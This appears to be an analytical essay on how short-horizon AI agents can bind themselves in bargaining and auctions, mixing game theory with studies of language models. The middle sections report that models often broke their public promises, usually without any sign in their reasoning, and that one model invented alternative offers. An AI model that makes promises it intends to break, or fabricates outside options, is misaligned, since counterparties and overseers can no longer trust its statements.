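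The device also has to work within the agent's horizon. Suppose that instead of signing a contract, the agent places a deposit that it loses if it settles for less than 7. If the supplier holds out for 5, the agent can take the 5 and lose the deposit, or walk away from the deal and keep the deposit. The deposit must therefore be larger than 5 to hold the agent to its demand. It must also be forfeited before the agent's horizon ends. An agent that would lose its deposit next month does not count the loss, so it takes the 5, and a supplier that understands this will hold out. A contract enforced by a lawsuit months later has the same weakness. A payment system that refuses to complete a deal below 7 avoids it by removing the option, so the agent does not have to fear a penalty.

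Schlegel and Sun note that legal contracts are also incomplete and costly to enforce. They discuss a more mechanical device, the trusted execution environment, which is a protected part of a computer that runs code in isolation, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to tamper with it. An outside party can use "remote attestation" to verify cryptographically which code is running, so a supplier could in principle check that the program negotiating with it cannot accept less than 7. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on such hardware that exploit its timing and memory access patterns.

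Attestation also proves nothing about what happens outside the protected code. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda gives the example of two robots that inspect each other's programs before each presses a button. Unless they can also verify that the program controls the button press, a robot might press a different button from the one its program dictates. Similarly, a supplier that has verified the purchasing program may still suspect that an employee will step in and pay with a company credit card if the talks fail.

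A device can bind an agent by controlling what it knows. Schlegel and Sun describe a buyer haggling over a rug, who can visibly choose to forget how long the talks have lasted. They construct an equilibrium in which the buyer chooses to forget and keeps repeating its low offer. The seller gives in because holding out longer cannot change what the buyer believes. Humans cannot forget on command, but an AI agent could run in an environment that deletes the agent's record of earlier offers and provides proof of the deletion.

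### How long the binding must hold

A binding need only last until the counterparty's reply is final. In the split of 10, the supplier accepts at step 5, and the agent gains nothing from staying bound after that. The company needs the part this evening, so the purchasing agent's lock on its maximum price could lift tomorrow. A fairly weak device may therefore be enough in a short episode. If a manager can cancel the lock but the request takes a day to process, the lock can't be cancelled in time to affect this evening's purchase.

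A binding that the agent can cancel more quickly than this is worth much less. Once the supplier has refused, the agent gets nothing under its contract, so it would pay up to 5 to be released and accept the even split. The third party holding the contract has no reason to turn down a generous fee. A supplier that foresees this will refuse 3 and wait for the release. The contract works only if the third party cannot release the agent in time, or has a reason to refuse that outweighs the fee. This is harder to ensure with software, because a program may take less than a second to make a cancellation that takes an office a day.

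The supplier must also have nothing to gain by waiting for the binding to expire. Suppose the lock lifts after the agent's horizon ends, and the company would then agree to an even split. A supplier with a discount factor of 0.99 per step would rather wait up to 50 extra steps for 5 than take 3 at step 6. It therefore refuses the deal, and the agent loses both the 5 and the 1 it paid. How long the lock must last depends on the supplier's patience, so a short lock may not be enough even if the agent's horizon is short.

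How others respond to an agent can depend on what it will do after its own horizon ends. Schlegel and Sun describe a seller that meets the same customer on two days. The customer values the item equally on both days, at an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A seller that remembers a purchase can charge more on the second day, so the customer hesitates to buy on the first. If the seller counts its earnings from both days, it makes a total of 0.45 on average when it remembers and 0.5 when it can commit to forgetting.

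The effect is stronger for a seller that counts only today's revenue. If whoever sets tomorrow's price will use any record of today's purchase to maximize tomorrow's revenue, the best price today is 0.25. The customer buys only if the item is worth at least 0.5 to it, so the seller expects to earn 0.125. If the seller can prove that the record will be gone tomorrow, it can charge 0.5 and sell to the same half of customers, which doubles its expected revenue to 0.25. The binding has to hold tomorrow for this to work. It lowers tomorrow's expected revenue from about 0.31 to 0.25, but today's seller does not count that loss.

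### Promises made by language models

Many agents negotiate in ordinary language, where the easiest way to claim to be bound is to say so. Two experiments published in 2026 tested how closely language models keep to their public announcements when nothing enforces them.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models six one-shot games, with groups of three, four or five players. In one, diners share a bill equally and each chooses a cheap or an expensive dish. In another, fishermen decide how much to take from a lake that collapses if they take too much in total. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual move. They assigned the announcements themselves so that every model would face the same opportunities. They sampled each decision five times and used the most common answer.

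On average, the models broke the assigned promise in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, and barely changed with group size. When a model could gain by breaking its promise without harming the group, it did so 72.9% of the time on average, compared with 38.4% when its gain would come at the group's expense.

A model that completely ignored its promise would break it about 67% of the time, if the experiment assigned all promises equally often and gave each game equal weight. That baseline is the average of one half for the three games with two moves and five sixths for the three games with six. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7% at every group size. The average rate of 56.6% suggests that an assigned promise has some influence on what models do, but not much.

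The prompt told the models to maximise their outcome, and they faced no penalty for breaking a promise. A short-horizon agent that announces a demand without a commitment device is in the same position. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, most of this reasoning showed little or no sign that the model recognised it was breaking a promise. A counterparty that could read the agent's reasoning would therefore often get no warning.

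Models might take promises more seriously when they choose them themselves. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 choose their announcements in the same six games. Groups of five played ten rounds, with 20 trials in each condition. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and chose its move after seeing the others' announcements. It also rated how much it trusted each of the others, and received those ratings in the next round.

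In groups made up of a single model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate in any game | Highest rate in any game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 61.9% |

Where deviation was most common, it already appeared in the private plan in more than 90% of cases. The researchers caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the move. Repetition sometimes made announcements more accurate. In the dining game, Claude broke all its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds.

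Models in mixed groups also interpreted announcements differently. In the dining game, everyone gets 3 if all choose the cheap dish and 2 if all choose the expensive one, but each diner does better by choosing the expensive dish whatever the others do. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents tended to choose the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, while the others chose the expensive one. When Llama announced first, it averaged 0.82 a round and the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. They were wider when Llama announced last, after hearing all the others. The differences were much smaller in most of the other games, where believing an announcement benefits the announcer less directly.

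When Claude and GPT played each other, both initially announced the cheap dish but usually chose the expensive one. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced the expensive dish, and each still earned 2. The announcements had become accurate without changing what either model chose.

These games are not negotiations, so the rates do not apply directly to an agent that demands 7 out of 10. They do suggest that an agent cannot rely on words alone to change a reply. An announcement may be enough if the counterparty treats it as a commitment, as Llama appeared to do, but if the counterparty discounts announcements, the agent needs a binding that the counterparty can check for itself.

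## Negotiation within one episode

In the earlier examples, we assumed that without binding, the agent and the supplier would split the 10 evenly. Bargaining theorists derive the split from the order in which the parties make offers. Suppose the two take turns proposing a division, and the amount shrinks by 10% after each refusal. The supplier proposes in round 1, when there is 10 to divide, the agent in round 2, when 9 is left, and the supplier again in round 3, when 8.1 is left. If the agent refuses that last offer, both get nothing.

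Backward induction starts from round 3, where the agent would accept an offer of almost nothing, so the supplier would keep 8.1. In round 2 the agent would therefore have to offer the supplier 8.1 and could keep only 0.9. So in round 1 the supplier offers 0.9 and keeps 9.1, and the agent accepts because it would get no more by refusing.

Now suppose that before round 1 the agent can hand the talks over to a program that nobody can change. In every round the program asks for 5, accepts 5 or more, and refuses anything less. The supplier would keep 4 if it settled in round 2 and 3.1 if it settled in round 3, so it offers 5 straight away. Binding raises the agent's payoff from 0.9 to 5. The binding, the supplier's reply and the payment all happen before the episode ends.

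The result depends on the terms of the binding. If the program sets only a minimum of 5, and the agent can ask for more on its own turn, the agent gets 5.9. This is because in round 2 it would offer the supplier the 3.1 that the supplier could get by waiting and keep the other 5.9, so the supplier has to offer the agent 5.9 in round 1. If the minimum lapses after round 1, the supplier lets that round pass without a deal and collects 8.1 in round 2, leaving the agent with 0.9. But if the party about to respond can make a new binding in every round, the original shares are reversed, and the agent gets 9.1.

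The agent's gain from commitment also depends heavily on whether there is a fixed last round. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* traces the basic reasoning to Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, in which each proposer offers just enough to make the other side indifferent between accepting and waiting. With no last round and the same 10% shrinkage, the supplier would get about 5.26 and the agent 4.74, so the program that asks for 5 would gain the agent only 0.26. It gains 4.1 in the three-round version because the supplier would otherwise have the final say.

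### Bargaining power as the inability to concede

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why such a program works in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which considers negotiations where more for one side means less for the other. There is usually a range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. At any deal in that range, at least one side would have given more ground if it had to, and the other knows this. Schelling wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength" because a party concedes when it thinks the other will not, which gives an advantage to a party that can no longer concede.

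In his main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he would rather walk away. If the seller can see the bet and prefers $16,000 to no sale, the seller has to accept that price.

Like the agent's contract, the bet fails if the third party agrees to release the buyer. Schelling noted that the seller can get this release by offering the third party a small sum and threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would earn the third party nothing. Contracts like this only move money between people, so a party that can bring everyone involved into the negotiation can undo them. Schelling suggested making bets with many people, or using an institution with a reputation for never renegotiating. A marketplace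 that runs price locks for thousands of buyers might be such an institution, because releasing one buyer would make all the other locks less credible.

A buyer can also send a delegate with fixed instructions. Schelling imagined one whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. In another version, a messenger carrying an offer is too far from home to receive new instructions before the deadline. The deadline helps to bind the messenger, and a deadline this evening could do the same for an AI agent if its company cannot reach it before then.

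Schelling also listed devices that rely on reputation, such as a union's claim that it would have to give every other employer the same concession. These devices are of little use to a short-horizon agent.

Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind a speaker absolutely. The first party to make a firm offer wins, because the other can only accept or refuse it. But if the parties bargain by letter, and a letter binds its writer from the moment of signing, each may sign before the other's letter arrives. They are then bound to incompatible demands, and there is no sale. A party known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because no news from the other side can deter it from binding itself.

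### When both sides can bind

The same thing can happen to the agent and the supplier. Suppose they are again splitting 10 without alternating offers, binding has no cost, and each must decide whether to bind itself to a demand of 7 before it knows what the other has done. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Supplier does not bind | Supplier binds |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent does not bind** | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
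| **Agent binds** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

If the supplier binds with probability p, the agent expects 7(1 − p) from binding and 5(1 − p) + 3p from not binding, so binding is better when p is below 0.4. The game has two equilibria in which exactly one party binds and a mixed equilibrium in which each binds with probability 0.4. In the mixed equilibrium, each party expects 4.2, less than the 5 it would get if neither could bind, and the talks end in impasse with probability 0.16.

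Larger demands make the mixed equilibrium worse for both parties. If each party can bind itself only to a demand of 5 + k, it does so with probability k/5 and has an expected payoff of 5 − k²/5.

| Demand | Probability that each party binds | Probability of impasse | Each party's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.8 |

This is a commitment race inside one episode. A party that saw the other bind itself first would accept 3 rather than get 0, so each has a reason to bind itself at the first opportunity, before it can know what the other is doing. The payoffs are the same for an agent whose horizon ends just after payment as for one with an unlimited horizon.

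### When a binding may fail

In the table, a party that binds itself is certain to stay bound. Vincent Crawford's two-stage model of 1982 relaxed this assumption. Both parties first announce demands at the same time. If the demands clash, each party privately learns its penalty for backing down and then chooses whether to do so. According to Dutta's summary in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford found that disagreement can occur, and that every equilibrium includes some chance of it when high penalties are unlikely.

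The split of 10 shows one reason weak commitments make some risk of disagreement unavoidable. Suppose a party can only attempt to bind itself to 7, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. If both attempts fail, the parties split the surplus evenly. If the supplier makes the attempt, the agent expects 5(1 − q²) from doing the same and 5 − 2q from holding back. A reliable commitment by the supplier would therefore deter the agent, but attempting is better whenever q is below 0.4. It is always better if the supplier holds back. Below that threshold, both parties make the attempt, and the talks fail with probability q². With q at 0.3, impasse occurs 9% of the time and each party expects 4.55.

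Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen extended this in 2008 by letting the parties choose how much to demand and charging them a small cost for binding themselves. If binding always works, repeatedly ruling out strategies that do worse than some alternative, whatever the other side does, leaves three outcomes: one party gets the whole surplus, the other party gets it, or conflict is highly likely. If attempts to bind succeed only with probability q, only one outcome remains, in which conflict occurs with probability q².

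The same arithmetic applies if both parties can attempt to commit to claiming all 10. If the supplier makes the attempt, an agent expects 5(1 − q) if it holds back and 5(1 − q²) if it also makes the attempt, so attempting is better for any q between 0 and 1. If attempts succeed 90% of the time, 81% of negotiations fail and each party expects only 0.95. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* stresses that this result depends on the parties being able to attempt commitment only before the negotiation begins, and on the possibility that attempts fail. Both conditions could easily hold for software agents that fix their settings at the start of an episode, using devices that do not always work.

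### When retreat has a known cost

Negotiations go much better when each side knows how much the other would lose by backing down, as in Abhinay Muthoo's 1996 model. Chlaß and Miettinen explain in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025) that the parties in such models reach an efficient deal, and that commitment typically affects only how they divide the surplus. Neither side makes a demand that it knows the other will not meet.

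*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) gives a more recent model, which shows how the cost of retreat can limit demands. Both parties announce demands in each round. If the demands clash, each party can stick to its own or accept what the other's demand leaves for it. Accepting carries a cost that rises with the amount conceded. If both stick, they start again in the next round, and the delay reduces the value of a deal.

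Suppose the supplier has demanded 6 out of 10 and incurs a penalty of 0.5 for every unit it gives up. If the agent demands 5, the supplier can concede one unit and get 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If the agent demands 9, the supplier would have to concede five units and get 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so it will not concede. An extreme demand strengthens the other side's commitment because it leaves that side no acceptable way to concede.

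Dutta focuses on equilibria that the parties would never both want to renegotiate. In these, they agree immediately. As the costs of conceding become very high, only one division survives. It matches the Kalai bargaining solution, which divides the gains in fixed proportions and is not the same as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in Kokotajlo's example. When payoffs and costs are linear, as in the example above, the proportions in this limit are

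agent's share / supplier's share = [k_A × (1 − δ_S)] / [k_S × (1 − δ_A)],

where k is a party's cost per unit conceded and δ is its discount factor per round. If the two have equal costs, but the agent's discount factor is 0.90 and the supplier's is 0.95, the agent gets only a third of the surplus. If the agent can double its own cost of conceding, it gets half. An impatient agent can therefore use a binding device to make up for its impatience.

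The model also has equilibria with delay, in which both sides start with extreme demands and soften them over time. An agent with a fixed horizon can do badly in these equilibria, because the sides may soften their demands too late.

### Stubbornness within a single bargain

In 2000, Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul showed how a bargainer can become committed without a commitment device. Their model allows a small chance that each party is stubborn and will never lower its demand. A flexible party can pretend to be stubborn, and it becomes more convincing the longer it holds out.

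Suppose the agent and the supplier both demand 7, and each minute of delay reduces the value of any deal by 1%. A flexible supplier can give in now and get 3. If it waits a minute, it loses about 0.03 but gains an extra 4 if the agent gives in first. It is therefore indifferent between waiting and giving in if the agent gives in with a probability of 0.75% per minute, and the same is true for the agent. If 5% of agents and 5% of suppliers never give in, the stand-off can last about 400 minutes before only these stubborn parties would still be holding out. A flexible party's expected payoff is only 3, the same as if it had given in at the start.

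A short-horizon agent can benefit from this kind of reputation, but holding out is less convincing if its horizon is much shorter than the possible stand-off. A supplier that believes the agent is flexible, and knows that its horizon ends in an hour, expects it to accept 3 before then, leaving 7 for the supplier. Waiting the full hour for 7 is worth about 3.8 to the supplier, more than the 3 it would get by conceding now. A contract would avoid this problem if it held past the hour and the supplier could not gain by waiting longer.

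Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, combined delay with commitments that lapse at random. In the equilibrium they study, both parties commit to incompatible offers at the start and reach a deal once one of the commitments lapses. A higher chance of lapsing makes the final terms more equal. For an agent with a finite horizon, it also affects whether the parties reach a deal in time. If each commitment has a 10% chance of lapsing at every step, both are still in force after four steps in 43% of cases. An agent that counts only those four steps would get nothing in these cases.

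### What people do when they can bind themselves

The mixed equilibrium suggests that negotiations will often end badly when both sides bind themselves, but people can do much better. In an experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen, pairs of people bargained over 12 euros. The proposer made a single offer, which the responder accepted or refused. Without a deal, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Nobody played the same partner twice, so nobody could build a reputation.

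In one treatment, the responder could first bind itself to refuse anything below a chosen amount, and the proposer saw this before making the offer. Backward induction predicts that the responder will demand 10, leaving the proposer with the 2 it would get anyway. In another treatment, both could bind themselves at the same time. The proposer gains nothing by binding itself, because it can wait and adjust its offer to the responder's chosen minimum. Selfish players are therefore again predicted to settle on 10 for the responder, if the proposer allows for even a little uncertainty about what the responder will do.

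Responders bound themselves to roughly an even split. They were less aggressive than proposers in an ordinary ultimatum game, where nobody could bind themselves. When both sides could bind, responders kept even closer to an even split, and proposers bound themselves to it as well. By the later rounds, almost every pair in both treatments that allowed binding reached a deal, while refusals in the ordinary game still wasted a significant part of the surplus. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity fit these results best.

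The calculation for the split of 10 allowed only one binding demand, for 7. When people could choose their demands freely, they found one that both sides could meet. This result is encouraging, but it depends on a shared idea of an even split, which may be harder to find in a contract with many terms.

Another experiment, by Chen and colleagues in 2024, gives more reason for concern. As Chlaß and Miettinen describe it, responders chose both a minimum offer and how much they would lose by backing down. Proposers conceded more when the responder would lose too much by backing down. Under the theory, a party that learns of a binding demand should give way, but responders committed in much the same way whether or not they knew what the proposer had committed to.

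### Refusing just often enough

The race depends on each party being willing to accept 3 when the other has bound itself to demanding 7. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has worked on decision theory, argued in reply to Kokotajlo that a sensible agent would not always accept. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks 5 out of 10 is fair, and someone demands 6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing if he refuses. He would give in with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other party would then expect slightly less than 5 and would have done better to ask for 5.

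By the same rule, an agent should accept a demand of 7 slightly less than 5/7 (about 71%) of the time. If it accepts 70% of the time, a supplier that binds itself to 7 can expect 4.9, which is less than the 5 it could have had, so a supplier that knows the rule will not bind itself. If both parties follow the rule, binding is never worthwhile for either, whatever the other does. Neither races to bind itself, and they split the surplus evenly.

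The rule is also less destructive than refusing every unfair demand. If a supplier sincerely believes 5.5 is its fair share, the talks break down only about 9% of the time.

However, the supplier may already have locked in its demand. Refusing then cannot change the demand, and accepting 70% of the time gives the agent an expected 2.1, compared with 3 from always accepting. An agent that chooses entirely by expected consequences will abandon the rule, and a supplier that foresees this will demand 7. The agent must therefore commit to the rule before the supplier commits to its demand, and the supplier must be able to check the probability of refusal. This makes the rule one of the mixed commitments that are hard to observe.

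Whether such a commitment is worthwhile depends on how many suppliers learn of it in time. Suppose a fraction r of them irrevocably demand 7 before learning of the rule, and the others accept an even split once they learn of it. An agent that follows the rule expects 5(1 − r) + 2.1r. An agent that always gives in gets 3, since every supplier will demand 7. The rule is better unless more than about 69% of suppliers make their demands before learning of it.

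Yudkowsky doubted that locking in a demand early would help the supplier, because a supplier that anticipates the rule gains nothing by committing before the agent does. That is right for such a supplier, but one that commits without thinking about the agent, or that expects agents to give in, can still cause an impasse.

The two sides may also disagree about what is fair. A supplier that considers 7 its fair share could apply the same rule to the agent. It would think the agent entitled to only 3, so it would accept the agent's demand for 5 slightly less than 60% of the time. Each party would then punish the other for a demand the other considers reasonable.

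Kokotajlo largely agreed that agents following a rule like Yudkowsky's would avoid the worst outcomes. He pointed out that they are not consequentialists in his narrow sense, because they sometimes refuse an offer that would leave them better off. He still worried that the AIs people build might not reason this way.

### How language models negotiate

The agents in these models work out how a binding commitment changes the other side's options and adjust their demands accordingly. Language models often have trouble using such information, even when they clearly have it.

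Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty, and repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The models' written reasoning showed that they took in this information early and mostly accurately, but it did not reliably help the side that had it.

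When only the seller had the summary, its average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, on a scale where 0 means walking away and 1 is the ideal contract. The buyer's score rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The seller tended to use what it knew to accommodate the buyer without asking for enough in return. The researchers then required both sides to state what they would give and what they wanted back before each offer. This did not make the deals more efficient. When each side knew the other's priorities, it also raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from 13% to 20%.

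Across 123 sales of the same type of car, the final price closely followed the first price either side proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. The models chose their own opening prices, so this does not prove that the openings caused the result. If they did, an agent negotiating with one of these models might get much of the benefit of a binding demand just by proposing a price first.

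*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in a negotiation over a house. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept as little as $225,000. People typically settled at $230,000. Four small OpenAI models, each negotiating with itself in ordinary language, had median prices between $225,000 and $228,500.

The researchers also measured rigidity, which is near 1 for a party that makes its concessions in one short burst and near 0 for one that concedes steadily. Human buyers scored 0.64, while buyers using GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008. Sellers using GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74, about the same as human sellers. A model can thus be rigid in one role and very flexible in another without being bound by a commitment in either.

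Shah and colleagues then varied each side's time pressure and best alternative to a deal, but the models often did not respond to these changes. For instance, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak. A counterparty that overlooks such advantages might also overlook a binding commitment. The models also sometimes made up constraints that did not actually bind them. In the ordinary-language negotiations, o4-mini invented an alternative offer 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people.

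These were small models, and larger ones avoid some of the same mistakes. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the level of demand bargained over a quantity and a payment with a seller who did not. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while the flagship models never did.

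The models reached a deal 98.9% of the time, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. This delay wasted 21% to 34% of the possible surplus, depending on how heavily it was penalized. Long delays make a deal and its payoff less likely to fall within a short horizon.

The finding most relevant to binding concerns patience. Liang and Xu distinguish a company's actual cost of delay from the discount factor it writes into its agent's instructions. The prompts told both sides how patient each agent was supposed to be, and these stated levels accounted for 90% of the variation that the experimental design could explain in how the surplus was divided. This resembles Schelling's suggestion of sending a delegate whose incentives differ from one's own, but here the company sets the incentives and the other side learns them from its own prompt. In a real negotiation,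 the other side could not verify a claim of patience unless it could inspect the instructions.

Reaching a deal is no longer a very informative test of strong models. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents, including leading systems, in 1,800 price negotiations each against a simulated counterparty. The strongest models almost always made a deal when one was possible, but differed considerably in how much of the surplus they captured. An agent could make an offer, accept or reject. The rules prevented it from withdrawing a concession, but it had no way to prevent itself from making another.

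*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the effects of binding commitments, though not with language models. Several players negotiate in pairs over a fixed number of turns. Each deal permanently commits the two players to certain actions, which changes what everyone can achieve in later deals. Players receive their payoffs only at the end, so all the consequences of an early commitment fall within one episode.

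One study compared simple planning methods with two learning methods. One planning method considers only the value of current commitments. Another assumes that the agent's preferred goals will be met anyway, so it is more cautious about adding commitments. A third assumes that other players may carry out credible threats, so it more readily accepts a loss now to secure progress early. No method was best in every type of game. The value of committing early depended on features such as whether a goal yields value gradually or only once every required action is in place.

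A player in this benchmark can bind itself only through a deal that another player accepts. It cannot restrict its own choices before the talks begin, or commit to refusing an offer.

None of these five studies tests whether an AI agent will bind itself in order to change the other side's reply. A direct test could adapt Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, with language models in place of people. It would compare negotiations in which neither side can lock in a minimum, only the responder can, or both can. It could also vary whether the agent receives its reward before or after its horizon ends.

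## Auctions within one episode

In an auction, a bidder may commit in advance to a course of action so that rivals stay away or bid less, and a seller may do so to make buyers bid more. An online auction can open, close and settle within one episode, so a short-horizon agent often benefits from these responses before its horizon ends.

In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A second-price auction works the same way, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending auction, the price rises until one bidder remains. In any of these formats, the seller can set a reserve price, below which it will not sell.

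### Keeping a rival out

In a second-price auction, a bidder that cannot influence its rivals does best to bid what the item is worth to it. Its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so the only extra auctions it could win by bidding higher are ones where it would pay more than the item is worth to it.

Suppose the item is worth 6 to the agent and 8 to its only rival, and both know this. The reserve price is zero, and entering the auction costs the rival 1. The rival expects the agent to bid 6, so it enters, wins at a price of 6 and nets 8 − 6 − 1 = 1, while the agent gets nothing.

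Now suppose that before the rival decides whether to enter, the agent visibly binds itself to bid 7.5. The rival would net 8 − 7.5 − 1 = −0.5 by entering, so it stays out. The agent is the only bidder and wins at the reserve of zero, for a gain of 6. Committing to any bid above 7 would also have kept the rival out. This can all happen within an hour, so the agent gains even if it cares only about today.

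The rival strictly prefers to stay out only because of the entry cost. If entry were free, the rival would enter and win at 7.5. The agent could commit to 10 instead, but the rival would lose nothing by bidding 8, and if it did, the agent would pay 8 for an item worth 6. McAfee and Vincent (1997), in *Sequentially Optimal Auctions*, note that second-price auctions do have equilibria in which one bidder bids very high and all the others bid low. But the others have no positive reason to bid low, so the agent could not count on them to do so.

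If the rival does not see the binding, it enters and wins at 7.5. It ends up 0.5 worse off than if it had stayed out, and the agent gets nothing. The result is the same if the rival has already entered, because it cannot recover the 1 it has spent, and winning at 7.5 still gains it 0.5.

In both cases the agent loses only what it paid to bind itself, since it would have lost the auction anyway. An unnoticed binding is much less harmful here than in the split of 10. If binding costs 1, it is worthwhile if the rival notices it more than one time in six, compared with six times in seven in the split. But an agent that is unsure how much the rival values the item takes a larger risk. A rival that values it at 7.2 and overlooks the binding would enter, expecting to win at 6. The agent would then win at 7.2 and lose 1.2.

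The rival may also be able to commit. If the agent commits to bidding 9 and the rival commits to entering and bidding 10, the rival pays 9 for an item worth 8, plus its entry cost. Unlike conflicting commitments in a negotiation, these still lead to a sale, and the seller receives the 9.

A bidder can also bind itself to bid low. *Optimal commitments in auctions with incomplete information* (Wang and Tang, 2015) studies a first-price auction in which one bidder commits to a rule that sets its bid for every value it might place on the item. The rival learns the rule but not the value. If each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, then without the commitment each would bid half its value and gain 1.67 on average.

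In their first example, the leader commits to bidding its value squared, divided by 20. A leader with a value of 4 then bids 0.8 rather than 2. The rival expects weaker competition and bids a third of its value, and the leader's average gain rises to 2.03. The best rule raises it to about 2.2. In one of Wang and Tang's examples, the leader commits to effectively giving up on winning 78% of the time, when its value is low, and to bidding more than its value 4% of the time, when its value is high. The high bids lead the rival to bid less, which benefits the leader when its value is in the middle.

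The benefits of a rule like this are averages over all the values the agent might have had, so it matters a great deal whether the episode starts before or after the agent learns its value. If the episode starts once the agent knows that the item is worth 2 to it, following the squared rule would cut its expected gain from 0.2 to about 0.11, even if the rival learned nothing from the agent's choice. For an agent with a value of 8, the rule would raise the expected gain from 3.2 to 4.6. If only agents with high values adopted the rule, the rival would soon work out that an agent adopting it had a high value. The agent's company could avoid this by fixing the rule before any value is known.

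Bidders can also make their commitments depend on one another's. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023) finds that such commitments can lead buyers to spontaneously conspire against the auctioneer.

### Jump bids

In ascending auctions, bidders sometimes raise the price by far more than they need to. Most theories explain these jump bids by a mechanism other than precommitment, though the bids can look like it.

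*A Theory of Costly Sequential Bidding*, a summary of a Review of Finance article, describes an auction for a painting worth $5,000 to one bidder, with bidding starting at $1,000 and rising in steps of $100. The bidder opens at $2,000. A rival who values the painting at $2,500 could bid more, but takes the jump as a sign that the first bidder's value is high. If bidding is costly, the rival may decide not to spend money on an auction they will probably lose.

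Daniel and Hirshleifer (2018) show that bidding proceeds in jumps even when the cost of a bid is close to zero. This matters for software agents, which can bid at very little cost. In their model, jumps reveal the bidders' values so quickly that the contest ends after a few bids. In *Strategic Jump Bidding in English Auctions*, Avery (1998) explains jump bids without assuming bidding costs. He studied items whose values to different bidders tend to rise and fall together, and found equilibria in which a jump bid determines who will bid aggressively afterwards and who will hold back. All the bidders can do better in these equilibria than in the symmetric equilibrium of a second-price auction.

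A jump bid commits the bidder only to paying the $2,000 if nobody bids higher. The rival stays out because of what it now believes about the bidder's value. In the entry example, the rival already knew that the item was worth only 6 to the agent, so a signal of strength would have given it no new information. It stayed out because the binding changed what the agent would bid.

A jump bid could also keep that rival out. If a counterbid costs the rival 1, an opening bid of 7.5 works as well as the binding did, but the agent then has to pay 7.5 and loses 1.5. To gain from deterrence in an ascending auction, the agent needs a separate device, such as a visible program that starts at zero and will keep outbidding the rival up to 7.5.

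Evidence on how people use jump bids is mixed. *Jump Bidding Strategies in Internet Auctions* found, across hundreds of online auctions, that jumps were more common early on, when they have more strategic value. Estimates from computer monitor sales in *Strategy in eBay Auctions* (Hasker, Sickles and a co-author, 2004) reject Avery's kind of jump bidding. In the experiments in *Does Jump-bidding Increase Sellers' Revenue?* (Lim and Xiong, 2015), sellers earned significantly more when bidders jumped, although Avery's and Daniel and Hirshleifer's models implied they would earn less. Lim and Xiong attribute this to bidders' risk aversion. A short-horizon agent could therefore have good reason to make a jump bid and still pay more than it needed to.

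### Language models as bidders

Recent experiments with language-model bidders give them little opportunity to use any of these strategies. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) puts three models in an auction and gives each a value between 0 and 49. In the second-price version, the models submit their bids simultaneously. In the ascending version, the price rises in fixed steps and each model chooses only whether to stay or leave, without being told when others leave. A model cannot make a jump bid, and if it binds itself, its rivals cannot react before they bid.

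*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) has a model make 100 bidding decisions in first-price auctions, replicating a human study of regret. The model sees the results of earlier rounds but can only name a bid. No experiment seems to have let a language-model bidder bind itself before its rivals decide whether to enter. These experiments can show how well models bid under fixed rules, but they provide little evidence about whether a model would think of binding itself to 7.5 unprompted, or stay out when a rival was bound.

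### A reserve price that holds

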